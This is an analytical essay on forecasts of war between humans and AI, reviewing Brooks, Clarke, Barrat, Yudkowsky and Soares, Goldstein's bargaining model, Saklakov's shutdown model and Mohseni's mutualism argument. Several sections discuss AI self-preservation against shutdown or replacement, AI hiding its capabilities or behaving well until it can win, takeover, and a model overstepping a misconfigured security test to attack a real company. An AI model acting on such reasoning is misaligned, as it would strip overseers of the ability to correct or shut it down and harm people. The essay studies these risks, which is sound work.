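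He extrapolates the death toll from past wars. His graph shows one million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If we take 75 million for the Second, the toll rose 75-fold in the 130 years to 1945, and another 75-fold rise would bring it to more than five billion by 2075. Three wars are little evidence for such a forecast. Even if the trend is real, it only indicates how many people a great war would kill, and gives no reason to expect one.

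This forecast is not technodamnation in Brooks's sense, because the war is fought over the machines and they take no part in it. It may still be the most plausible of the forecasts, since it assumes people will behave much as they have before.

### Clarke, Barrat and competition for survival

Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, thought that humans would probably have to compete for survival with superintelligent machines, and that we would lose because intelligence will win out. He wasn't specific about what would happen. He told the film-maker James Barrat this in 2000, in an interview for a documentary. Barrat recalled it years later in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, an interview about his own book *Our Final Invention* (2013). Barrat also interviewed Brooks for the documentary, and Brooks insisted that robots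 would be our allies.

Clarke's forecast treats machines as a rival species. Species compete when they need the same thing and there isn't enough of it for both. Machines need energy, land and materials, though not food. A data centre and a wheat field can coexist, so the competition would become a matter of survival only if the machines kept expanding.

Our own species' record is also less one-sided than Clarke's remark suggests. Nearly every living animal is less intelligent than we are, yet rats thrive by living near us. We have driven many other species to extinction, but mostly by taking over their habitats rather than by waging war on them.

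Animals try to survive because natural selection removed the ones that didn't, whereas people choose which machines to keep, usually because they are useful. Clarke's rival machines therefore need some other reason to compete. Barrat argues that a machine with almost any goal, such as playing chess or picking stocks, will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. He concludes that machines that can improve themselves will develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, and "won't hesitate to beg, borrow, steal and worse".

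This is a better argument than the analogy with species, because it doesn't require machines to resemble animals. But it shows only that such behaviour would help a machine achieve its goal. Barrat has not established that a machine "won't hesitate", because how far it would go depends on how well it plans, how much it knows about its situation and what its makers have trained it to avoid. He also predicts that AI weapons "eventually will turn against us", without giving a separate reason.

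### The forecasts of 2025

The best-known recent forecasts are grimmer than Clarke's and contain less fighting. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the worse one, AI systems that people have come to rely on wait until 2030 and then release biological weapons, which kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

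The machines make sure before they attack that people have no chance to fight back, so this is a war only in the sense that pest control is. These works forecast something worse than a robot war, and the reasons they give are also reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Anyone who cites them as evidence that experts expect one has misread them.

### Indifference instead of hatred

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, objects that people who expect a machine uprising assume an intelligent machine will suddenly acquire human emotions such as malice, or human needs such as autonomy, without explaining where these would come from. He thinks we can safely ignore that possibility. He sees a danger instead in a superintelligence that would lack such feelings and not care about us.

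Eden's examples of harm through indifference come from how humans treat other animals. We keep pigs in cramped cages because we like bacon, not because we want to enslave the species. People hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to do so. Motorway builders don't hate the ants whose nest they destroy. Eden adds that the indifference may grow with the gap in intelligence.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more exact version in a reply to Brooks and others, quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. If a system can set *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so does not count against the objective. For example, a system might run a steel mill with the sole objective of producing as much steel as possible. It controls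 the furnaces, the supply of ore and the amount of water that the mill takes from the river. If the last litre of river water would cool a furnace slightly better, the system takes it and the fish die, even though killing them is not part of its objective.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale during a security test. Suppose a developer asks an AI model to break into a simulated company, but a configuration mistake has connected the model to the internet. A model trying only to complete the exercise might break into a real company instead, harming its owners without any hostility toward them.

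Eden's objection removes the hatred from the uprising story but leaves room for conflict. People who live downstream of the steel mill will try to shut it down, and a system that can foresee this has a reason to stop them. MIRI expects a sufficiently capable planner to treat humans "as resources or competition", which is opposition in Brooks's sense, without ill will. The philosopher John Searle, whom MIRI also answers, argued that computers cannot have real malice because they are not conscious. He may be right, but a system that is not conscious could still run a mill that drains the river.

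In an essay on mistakes in forecasting AI, Brooks (2017) rejects the idea that machines will harm us through indifference, as well as the idea that they will be evil. He wrote that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding the problems it was causing us. This is probably true, but a machine could understand a problem without caring about it, just as pig farmers can know that pigs dislike cages and still use them. Brooks would have a stronger case if he argued that developers can train machines to care, since today's AI assistants are fairly good at working out what people want and usually try to provide it. Safety would then depend on the training going well, which is roughly what the people he was criticising had said.

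### A machine too strong to fight

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the forecast of a war on different grounds. They expect a superintelligence to be so far ahead of humans that we could not put up a fight. They argue that we can be confident of losing without knowing how, just as we can predict that a top chess program will beat a beginner without predicting its moves. A superintelligence would also have no reason to reveal its intentions early. It could behave well until it was able to win quickly, so people would never get the chance to organise a resistance like the one in *The Terminator*.

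If this is right, there will be no war, and we are in a considerably worse position than if one were coming. But the argument assumes that the first machine to turn against us will be far stronger than we are. Suppose instead that machines improve more slowly, so that for some years the best of them could do a great deal of damage but would probably lose. Such a machine should normally wait, but waiting is no use if its makers are about to replace it with a model that has different goals. A machine with a one in ten chance of success today and none next month has some reason to try today. Like the Terrans, it would have to act before its chance is gone. The result might be a failed coup or a short, nasty war. Open conflict is therefore most likely when machines are strong enough to try something but too weak to be sure of winning.

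Machines would also need to keep the power on after they had won. Brooks gives examples of how slowly the physical world changes. In 2017 he still saw factory PCs running Windows 3.0, which dates from 1990, and the launch system for America's land-based nuclear missiles used eight-inch floppy disks. New factories relied on controllers whose programming imitates the electrical relays they replaced in 1968. He expected people to be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades". A machine that killed everyone during that time would have nobody to maintain its wiring, which is roughly Butler's reason for thinking that machines would look after us.

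The usual reply is that a clever machine would spare the electricians until it had robots to replace them, and could pay or deceive them in the meantime. That seems right, but the delay gives people more time to notice that something is wrong.

### Losing control without a battle

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without any machine attacking them. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests, to the extent that they do, partly because they need people. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and a company that depends on workers has to pay them.

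AI weakens this dependence by doing the work more cheaply. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters and more reason to pass laws that suit the companies. Culture may also come to depend less on people once machines produce most of what they read and watch, and provide much of their companionship. Each of these changes makes the others easier. All of this can happen without any machine seeking power, because people take each step to avoid falling behind competitors.

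Brooks offers horses as a reassuring comparison. We lived alongside them for thousands of years, though they were stronger than us and had desires of their own, and we never needed a theorem to prove that they were safe. But humans were more intelligent than horses. People never waged war on horses, but they stopped breeding most of them once engines could do the same work.

The main objection is that people, unlike horses, have votes and property. A society made rich by machines could tax the machines and share out the proceeds. Retired people do no paid work but have a great deal of political influence in most democracies, so a group can be economically useless without being powerless. But pensioners live in states that still need their children, and nobody has tried running a state that needs hardly anyone. It is hard to say how well the law would protect people in such a state.

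A slow loss of control could also lead to war, because people who realised late what had happened might rebel, as Butler urged them to. Humans would be starting that war, though, and if the police and the army were automated by then, the rebels would probably lose quickly.

### Why Brooks expected no conflict

Eden, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Kulveit's group all dispute the picture of a war but accept that the danger is real. Brooks argued that we need not fear the machines at all. When Salon (2002) asked him about robots taking over, he replied that they would not suddenly become smart enough. Long before they did, people would decide that "we don't like uppity robots and we'll put controls in them". He compared a lone genius secretly building a monster to somebody building a 747 in his backyard.

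The 2017 essay argues that less hostile machines will come before any evil superintelligence. The first will be arrogant and unpleasant, the next quite annoying, then really grumpy, and then belligerent but somewhat less intelligent than the superintelligence. People will adjust both the machines and the world around them at each stage, so the superintelligence will not take anyone by surprise.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written to rebut such arguments, replies that even a gradual transition might take only ten or twenty years, which is not long for governments and industries to adapt. It compares waiting for trouble to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already in flames. The comparison is a little unfair to Brooks, who expects many small failures first. One example would be a break-in during a badly configured security test, which would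 alert developers to a fault in their system while doing far less harm than the same fault might do in a stronger machine.

But small failures are a warning only of faults that appear while machines are weak. A machine that behaved well until it could win would skip the grumpy stage, or at least hide it. People also have to act on the warnings, and Brooks more or less assumes that they will. His confidence in controls is in tension with his view that it is a vain hope to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. He reasons that large teams working for years cannot prove that a 1,000-line program is secure against hackers. He aimed this argument at researchers who wanted such proofs, but it applies equally to anyone who plans to rely on adding controls.

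Brooks's other reason was that humans and machines will merge. In the 2008 special report to which Zorpette and Horgan also contributed, he wrote that machines will not take over from us because there will be no "us" for them to take over from. He expected people to bring the technologies used in robots "right into our own heads and bodies" and so always stay a step ahead of the machines.

Warwick thought humans would need to merge with machines to avoid being left behind, while Brooks thought they would merge anyway. BCS Edinburgh (2001) advertised a talk by Warwick about keeping control of intelligent machines by physically linking humans to them. He had already had a chip implanted in his body in 1998.

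Merging with machines might not prevent a war. Barrat objected that humans aren't reliably safe either, and that boosting the intelligence of an aggressive animal could multiply its aggression. The people who merged might also form a separate side, even if the machines never did. In de Garis's forecast, the growing number of Cyborgs alarms the Terrans and brings their first strike closer.

So far the merger is well behind schedule. As of 2026, brain implants that let people control a computer are still experimental, and only a small number of patients have them. Nearly everyone else uses AI through a screen. Meanwhile, the machines have improved greatly without merging with us. Brooks could still be right in the long run, but he claimed that we would always be a step ahead of the machines, and they are already ahead of us in several kinds of intellectual work.

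### Brooks's four tests in 2026

Brooks's prediction about timing has held up better than his prediction of a merger. In 2008 he strongly suspected that truly artificial intelligence would not arrive before 2030, which is still three years away in December 2026. Whether that guess still looks right depends largely on his four tests, which machines have not passed in the order a child would.

Object recognition at the level of a two-year-old was a serious obstacle in 2008. In the same special report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing machines for consciousness by asking them to describe a picture concisely, and wrote that no program came close to doing this. Ordinary chatbots now do it routinely. We can't conclude much about consciousness from this, but it is good evidence that machines have passed Brooks's test, at least for photographs.

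Language models have gone far beyond the language of a four-year-old. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, accepts that they are proficient but complains that they produce things that only sound like answers. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist in Apple's software. This is a fair complaint about an assistant, but because four-year-olds also make things up, it is a weaker objection to the claim that the models pass the test of matching a four-year-old's language.

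Robots clearly lack the dexterity of a six-year-old. Brooks writes that, apart from suction grippers, the robotic hands in wide use have hardly improved in 40 years. Children can reach for things they cannot see, handle several small objects in one hand, and open doors with unfamiliar handles. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from the summer of 2026, Brooks keeps to his forecast that dexterous robot hands will not be generally available before 2030. He has a commercial interest here, since his company sells non-humanoid warehouse robots, but he has also been building humanoids since 1992. A robot that packs one kind of part very reliably would not refute him, because a six-year-old can pick up almost anything.

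The social understanding of an eight-year-old is harder to judge. A language model can explain why a child who was left out of a party might be upset, and suggest something kind to say. But Brooks wants a machine with a continuing existence, which knows what has changed since yesterday and what people will expect tomorrow. He doesn't expect any robot before 2050 to understand humans the way a six-year-old does. Machines will therefore seem to have social understanding to someone who tests it with written questions, but not to someone who wants a robot to look after a frail grandparent.

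By Brooks's own standard, AGI has not arrived, and he may well be right about 2030. But some of the reasoning behind his caution no longer holds. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and he took this as a sign that machines were a long way from improving themselves. AI systems now write large programs, and developers use them to build the next generation of AI. In January 2026 Brooks acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called the field narrow. He also told the writer Martin Ford that he wasn't afraid of superintelligence arriving soon, because no existing system was nearly as good as an insect. Insects still get around a cluttered room better than most robots, but the comparison leaves out skills that AI systems now have, such as programming.

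MIRI had identified the underlying problem in 2015. Brooks had argued that nobody knows when human-level AI will come, but he also told people not to worry, because even with spectacular luck we might have machines with only the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. MIRI replied that if nobody knows, it could come soon as well as late. A well-informed person in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that aeroplanes were imminent, but had no grounds for being sure they were centuries away.

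The uneven results matter for the war as well as for the date. A machine that is excellent at language but poor at manual work can already do harm through computers, or by persuading people to act for it. It can also fire missiles or fly drones. But a war has to go on for some time, and someone has to repair the drones, load the missiles and mend the power lines. As long as humans do that work, machines cannot fight a long war against humanity without many humans on their side.

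## When two sides would fight: the bargaining model

People, companies and governments want different things all the time and very rarely fight wars over them. Most forecasts of a machine war explain why machines and people might want different things, but not why that would lead to war. Political scientists' bargaining model of war explains a war as the failure of two parties to reach or keep a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

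The standard version comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts with the fact that war is wasteful. Before fighting, two sides could agree to the same terms they would accept at the end of the war, and keep the soldiers and cities they would otherwise lose. Fearon grants that some leaders are irrational, and that others enjoy the gains from a war while their citizens suffer the losses. He sets these cases aside and asks whether sensible leaders who considered all the losses would ever fight. He finds two main reasons they might. Each side may have secrets about its strength or determination, and a motive to lie about them. Or there may be a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal later.

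The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and have roughly human-level power. He concludes that war would be relatively likely even without malice or stupidity on either side, because secrets and broken promises would be even bigger problems between humans and machines than between states.

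The assumption of conflicting goals is the most disputable. Goldstein supports it partly with examples of misalignment, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that soon began posting racist tweets, but Tay had no goal that it would have fought for. His better argument, which Barrat also used, is that a system with almost any goal will achieve it more easily with more power and resources.

### Why most rivals settle

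Suppose an AI and humanity dispute a prize worth 100, say the output of a country's power stations, and a war over it would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The winner would take the whole prize. If both sides put the AI's chance of winning at 0.5, the war is worth 50 minus 10, or 40, to each of them. Each side would therefore prefer any share above 40 to war, so any division that gives the AI between 40 and 60 is better for both. That range is 20 wide because the war would do 20 worth of damage in total.

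Making the AI stronger moves this range without shrinking it. If its chance of winning is 0.8, the range runs from 70 to 90. A deal in that range is bad for people, but still better for them than war. So a powerful opponent is a reason to expect poor terms, but not by itself a reason to expect war. This is a problem for Warwick's and Clarke's forecasts, which rely mostly on the machines being cleverer than we are.

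In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the winner gets the rest. With even odds and a fifth of the prize destroyed, the range is again 40 to 60. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning, the AI would accept no less than *p*(1 − *d*) and humanity no less than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so the AI's share can range from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). His paper gives the two minimum shares as the limits of the range.

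The result also requires that neither side enjoys gambling and that the parties can divide the prize. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, whose succession was the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon is not very worried about this, because one side can usually compensate the other with money, or they can draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really one of commitment. Drawing lots would work if each side could trust the other to accept losing.

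### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while humans put it at 0.4. The AI expects 70 minus 10 from a war, so it wants at least 60. Humans expect 60 minus 10, so they insist on keeping at least 50. That leaves at most 50 for the AI, so no deal is possible.

In general, a deal exists only if the gap between the two estimates is at most the total cost of the war divided by the prize. Here the gap is 0.3 and the limit is 20 divided by 100, or 0.2, so no deal exists. If the war cost each side 20 instead of 10, the limit would be 0.4 and they could settle. The gap can prevent a deal only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, so two pessimistic sides can always reach one.

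Goldstein gives many reasons why nobody would know the odds of winning. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into its chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight over computer networks rather than land, and use weapons that work on only one side, such as nerve gas, which harms people but not data centres. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Developers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals, and its behaviour in tests is an imperfect guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

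These are mostly reasons for uncertainty, though, and two sides that are equally unsure can agree on 0.5. Goldstein recognises this and adds that machines may analyse evidence differently from people, that both sides may bluff, and that many humans will be overconfident. Overconfidence seems the most likely to prevent a deal. People who think a machine could never be a serious opponent would put its chance of winning at zero and offer it at most 10, but an AI that put its own chance at 0.3 would want at least 20.

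Fearon is stricter about what counts as a rational disagreement. Two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something that the other doesn't. Sharing it would benefit both, since they could then find a deal, so Fearon asks what stops them from sharing it.

His best example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It would have preferred a compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

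An AI could be in the same position as Japan. It might prove its strength by describing a flaw in the software that runs the power grid, but engineers would then fix the flaw. It could announce that it was strong, but a weak AI would make the same announcement. Fearon argues that a signal is convincing only if it involves a loss or risk that a weaker party would be unwilling to accept, as when a state mobilises its troops. Blacking out a city for an hour would be convincing, but it might also start the war.

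### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides can go to war even when they agree on the odds of winning. Suppose there is a prize of 100 this year and another next year, and a war now would settle who gets both. Both sides know that the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and will be 0.8 next year. If humans fight now, they expect 0.7 times 200, minus the 10 they lose by fighting, which is 130. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year. Next year, a war would be worth only 20 minus 10 to them, so if the AI makes the offer, it need offer them only 10. Waiting therefore brings them at most 110, so they fight now.

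The AI expects to get only 50 from the war. If it could commit to giving humans 140 over the two years, it would keep 60, and both sides would be better off than if they fought. But to keep that promise, the AI would have to hand over 40 next year, when 10 would be enough to prevent a war. Humans can see this in advance, so they have no reason to believe the promise.

As Fearon points out, a declining party in this position attacks because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects the other side to attack. In the example, humans attack even though there would be no war next year. De Garis's Terrans have a similar reason to strike early, though they fear extermination rather than a bad bargain.

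Small changes to the numbers can prevent the war. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.5, humans would wait, because waiting could bring them 140. If humans made next year's offer, they could keep 30, and waiting would be as good as fighting. They would also wait if the war cost them more than 40. The example shows that a large, predictable shift in power can cause a war between parties who understand each other perfectly, but it doesn't show that every shift will.

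Goldstein expects AI to cause large shifts in power. Systems improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and they increasingly help to build their successors. Abrupt gains are the most dangerous, because if power shifts smoothly, rational parties may be able to adjust their deal as they go. Past attacks meant to prevent a shift in power include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

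Some bargains would themselves shift power between the two sides. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty with off-switches. An AI that agreed to have one would be weaker in every later dispute, and an AI that won the right to improve itself would be stronger. A compromise would still shift some power.

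He concentrates on AI as the rising party, but a model about to be replaced by a successor would be the declining one, like the humans in the example. Its developers might promise to preserve it or to consider its goals, but it would have to rely on their word after losing any power to object.

None of this makes war certain. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growing strength caused the First World War by itself, though it made German leaders more willing to risk war. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is close to random. States always have secrets and their power is always shifting, yet they are usually at peace. Goldstein gives good reasons to think that a deal with machines would be harder to reach than a deal between states, but he doesn't show how much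 harder, so his argument supports nothing more precise than "relatively likely".

### A machine that expects to be switched off

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026), Denis Saklakov models a single AI deciding whether to seize control. In the model, the AI earns one unit of reward for each step it runs, and humans have a fixed probability of switching it off at each step. The AI can instead take over, which reduces its reward once but ends the risk of shutdown.

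If the AI values each step 1 percent less than the one before and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 units to it and a takeover is worth 99 units, minus the losses from fighting. It fights if those losses are below 48.75 units. An AI that discounts each step by 10 percent and faces a 10 percent chance of shutdown fights only if the losses are below about 3.7 units. Patient machines are therefore more dangerous, because they place more value on the future they could lose.

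Saklakov then gives humans a choice between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. Peace can last only if the AI would lose something by fighting. Otherwise, humans expect an attack and try to prevent it. He concludes that developers must make sure AI systems would be worse off if they fought. An "aligned" AI never fights in the model, but this is almost true by definition, since he represents alignment as an enormous penalty for fighting.

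The results depend heavily on assuming that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the patient AI would need a better than even chance of success, even if attacking cost nothing. The model also leaves out bargaining. If humans cut the chance of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, the patient AI would fight only if the cost was below about 8. If they removed the risk entirely, it would have no reason to fight. Much of the conflict therefore arises because humans can't or won't promise to limit their use of the off-switch, and they have strong reasons not to promise that to a machine nobody fully understands.

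### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's other commitment problem concerns how bad a war would get. Enemies often observe limits while fighting, such as not using poison gas. He represents the choice between limited and total war as a game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both prefer a limited war, but holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks its enemy is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

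The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, options that stand out to everyone. If several people can win a prize by all choosing the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines and the line between soldiers and civilians work similarly. They usually work best when both sides have the same thing to lose, so that each can answer a violation in kind.

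Goldstein thinks many focal points would be missing between humans and machines. An AI may have no civilians or cities that we could threaten in return for attacks on ours. Data centres may stand inside human cities, so attacking one would kill people nearby. The usual ban on biological weapons would protect only humans, because machines can't get ill.

Fearon mentions games of this kind in passing and thinks a small number of parties could easily solve them by talking. Humans and AI systems can talk, but that may not be enough, because a side planning total war also wants its enemy to hold back and so has strong reason to promise restraint. There may also be more symmetry between the two sides than Goldstein suggests. Both need electricity, for example, so a rule against attacking power stations would protect them both. In any case, focal points matter mostly for how destructive a war would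 be, and less for whether one would start.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes to reduce disagreement by measuring AI capabilities better, studying how the systems work inside, and running war games. To slow shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI improves and stop systems from improving one another. To create focal points, he would separate civilian AI from military AI, and perhaps give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. Humans could also publish "price lists" that name, for each human city, a group of computers humans would destroy if that city were attacked.

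Some of these remedies work against each other. Aydin Mohseni, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), considers what happens if humans would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. If such systems are not too common and lose little by hiding their abilities, all of them hide them, including those that care about people, so hiding would not be a sign of bad intentions. A cap on capabilities could therefore make capabilities harder to measure.

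Goldstein also suggests making it harder for AI systems to act together by building many different kinds and attaching each to a human state. Giving them Antarctica would make it easier for them to coordinate, and the territory would be hard to take back. The Antarctica proposal makes more sense as a way to limit a war between two established powers than to prevent the second power from forming.

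He suggests bringing AI systems into democratic politics as well, since democracies rarely fight one another. But the voters in those democracies are humans, who cannot copy themselves. An AI that could make a million copies of itself before an election would raise problems that no democracy has had to solve.

### Rights for AI systems

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein developed the idea of trade with AI systems in a separate paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which dates from 2024 and which the Virginia Law Review published in 2026. They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They defend these rights as protection for humans rather than as something we owe to machines.

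They begin with a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both do, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. Rights are supposed to change this by making a long series of small trades possible. Each side then has something to lose by destroying the other, much as trade is supposed to discourage war between states.

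Fearon's work suggests that repeated dealings alone don't keep the peace between some rivals. He compares them to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation doesn't deter them, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate. For peace to hold, future trade has to be valuable enough that each would rather keep the other alive. With Salib and Goldstein's numbers, trade would have to raise the value of peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack, so the two sides would need some trust in each other.

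Property could also make the AI stronger, because it could buy computers, hire people and pay for research. This shift in power might frighten humans into acting early. An AI with no legal way to get resources might steal them, so this objection isn't decisive. But the rights would be much safer if humans granted them while they could still enforce the limits.

Mohseni objects that trade keeps the peace only while it is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement, and its value falls as the AI needs people less. Courts could still protect us if somebody could enforce their judgments against the AI. If other AI systems did the enforcing, our safety would depend on what those systems cared about. Salib and Goldstein partly anticipate the objection, since they exclude from their argument the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking.

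### Whether the machines would form a side

The bargaining model has two parties, and it isn't obvious that AI systems would form one of them. Goldstein describes how they might organise, starting with strikes at the companies that use them, then pooling money to pay for research, and later hiring their own police and collecting taxes. They could vote online and punish defectors with cyberattacks. He adds that they would not need a government, since most wars today are civil wars and a loosely organised group can fight as guerrillas. A single very powerful system or a swarm of copies might also be enough.

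All of this is possible, but he gives little reason to think that AI systems would want to do it together. Two systems can both have goals that conflict with ours without sharing any goals. A system that wants to make as much steel as possible gains nothing if one that wants to win at chess takes over the world. AI systems might share an interest in not being shut down, and copies of the same system might cooperate more readily. But a shared interest often isn't enough to organise even human workers, who have much more in common.

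Poor organisation among AI systems could make war more likely. A large group of them might be able to do a great deal of damage even if no one could make promises for all of them. Humans could reach a deal with some and still face attacks from the rest. The conflict might then look more like a long campaign of sabotage than a war between two armies.

Humanity isn't a single party either. Governments that distrust each other may each want AI systems on their side, and a government losing an ordinary war might offer a rebellious AI good terms. Such a conflict would have humans and machines on both sides, so it would only partly fit technodamnation.

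### Very unequal power

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human power because the model is of little use when one side is far stronger, as when humans step on anthills. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the AI has a 0.99 chance of winning, and fighting would set the AI back only 0.1 and humans 10. The AI would then want at least 98.9. Deals are still possible, but they leave people with at most 1.1. If negotiating is more trouble to the AI than that amount is worth, it will not negotiate.

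The model therefore fits badly with the view that a far stronger machine would not need to fight. It applies best to a period when each side could seriously hurt the other. Goldstein thinks this period covers a wide range of abilities, but it might be short if AI improves quickly. Quick improvement would also produce the largest shifts in power, so even a short period could be dangerous.

The start of the period is also hard to predict. As long as machines depend on people for repairs and electricity, even a war they won would do them great harm, and in the bargaining model the prospect of great harm makes a deal more likely.

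### Whether a peaceful deal would be good for people

A deal can be better than war and still be terrible. When someone hands their wallet to a mugger, both prefer that deal to a fight, but the victim would have been better off never meeting the mugger. In the first example above, people who had the whole prize before the AI arrived would keep between 40 and 60 of it, and that counts as a success in the bargaining model.

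Mohseni builds his argument on this difference. He borrows the word "mutualism" from biology for a relationship in which both parties do better than they would without each other. A party's no-interaction baseline is what it would have if the other did not exist, which for humans means life before AI. Its disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which can be well below their baseline if the AI can hurt them or take their resources.

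He then considers an AI that doesn't care about people. It will give them resources only to keep them contributing to its output. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. Let *x* be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before AI or to keep human labour and institutions going, whichever is larger. A deal that leaves both sides above their baselines exists only if *θ* < 1 − *x*.

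For example, suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's version of the model, people then need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. Assume this is also enough to keep them working. If the AI could produce 70 percent of its output without people, their help adds the other 30 percent, so it could leave them the fifth they need and still come out ahead. If it could produce 90 percent without them, it would leave them at most a tenth, and they would be worse off than if nobody had built it.

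Whether the condition is met depends on how much the AI relies on people, not on how capable it is. A system that is ten times as productive gains ten times as much from human help, but would also produce ten times as much alone. Even if the condition is met, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power would give people only what it had to.

People could also get better terms by threatening to harm the AI. If they could destroy 15 percent of its potential output, the AI that needs them for only 10 percent would give up as much as 25 percent to avoid a fight. That would keep people above their baseline, but the AI would then be better off without them, so the arrangement would no longer be mutualism. The threat would weaken as the AI's output grew, unless people's ability to do damage grew with it.

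Once the AI no longer needs or fears anyone, people stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. Mohseni finds that it would have to care almost exclusively about them if its own goals were insatiable, meaning that more capable systems always had better uses for the resources people need. Insatiability is the most doubtful of his assumptions. An AI with modest goals might take what it needed and leave people alone, and he accepts that they would then lose nothing. He also assumes, without proving it, that AI will come to depend on people less.

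His condition also treats humanity as one party. If an AI needs electricians but can hire them from many competing groups, the groups will undercut one another until each gets no more than its disagreement point. Only people who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, would have much influence over the terms. They might use that influence for everyone's benefit or only for their own.

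Mohseni recommends getting binding commitments from AI systems while people can still halt their development. The two-year example supports this, since the humans would accept a promise of 140 if they could rely on it. But nobody yet knows how to make a commitment binding on an AI that can outthink the people enforcing it.

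## How the story comes to be accepted as true

Most people who expect a machine war learned how it would go by watching it on screen, before they had heard any argument for it. Very few have worked out when a declining power should strike first. Psychologists and media researchers have studied several ways a fictional plot could come to be widely accepted as true. The general mechanisms are fairly well established, but there is much less evidence that they have made people believe this particular story, and some findings suggest they have not.

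### Vivid and familiar

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, they read out lists of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other, then asked whether each list had more men or more women. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

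Judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, known as the availability heuristic, works fairly well when our memories are a fair sample of the world. But no machine war has ever happened, so every example anyone can recall comes from fiction. Other ways AI might go badly have no equally famous scenes. Hardly anyone can picture a government slowly losing interest in its voters because it no longer needs their taxes. The heuristic should therefore make war seem likely compared with other AI dangers, even to people who think all of them are remote.

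*The Terminator* might change fewer minds than one might expect. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments that used AI to write personalised what-if scenarios about distant policy risks. The scenarios made the risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. The same increase in closeness was associated with a larger difference in attitudes to satellites than to science funding, perhaps because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Few people have firm opinions about a robot war, so a vivid scenario might move them, though a film might have less effect than these scenarios because it isn't tailored to each viewer.

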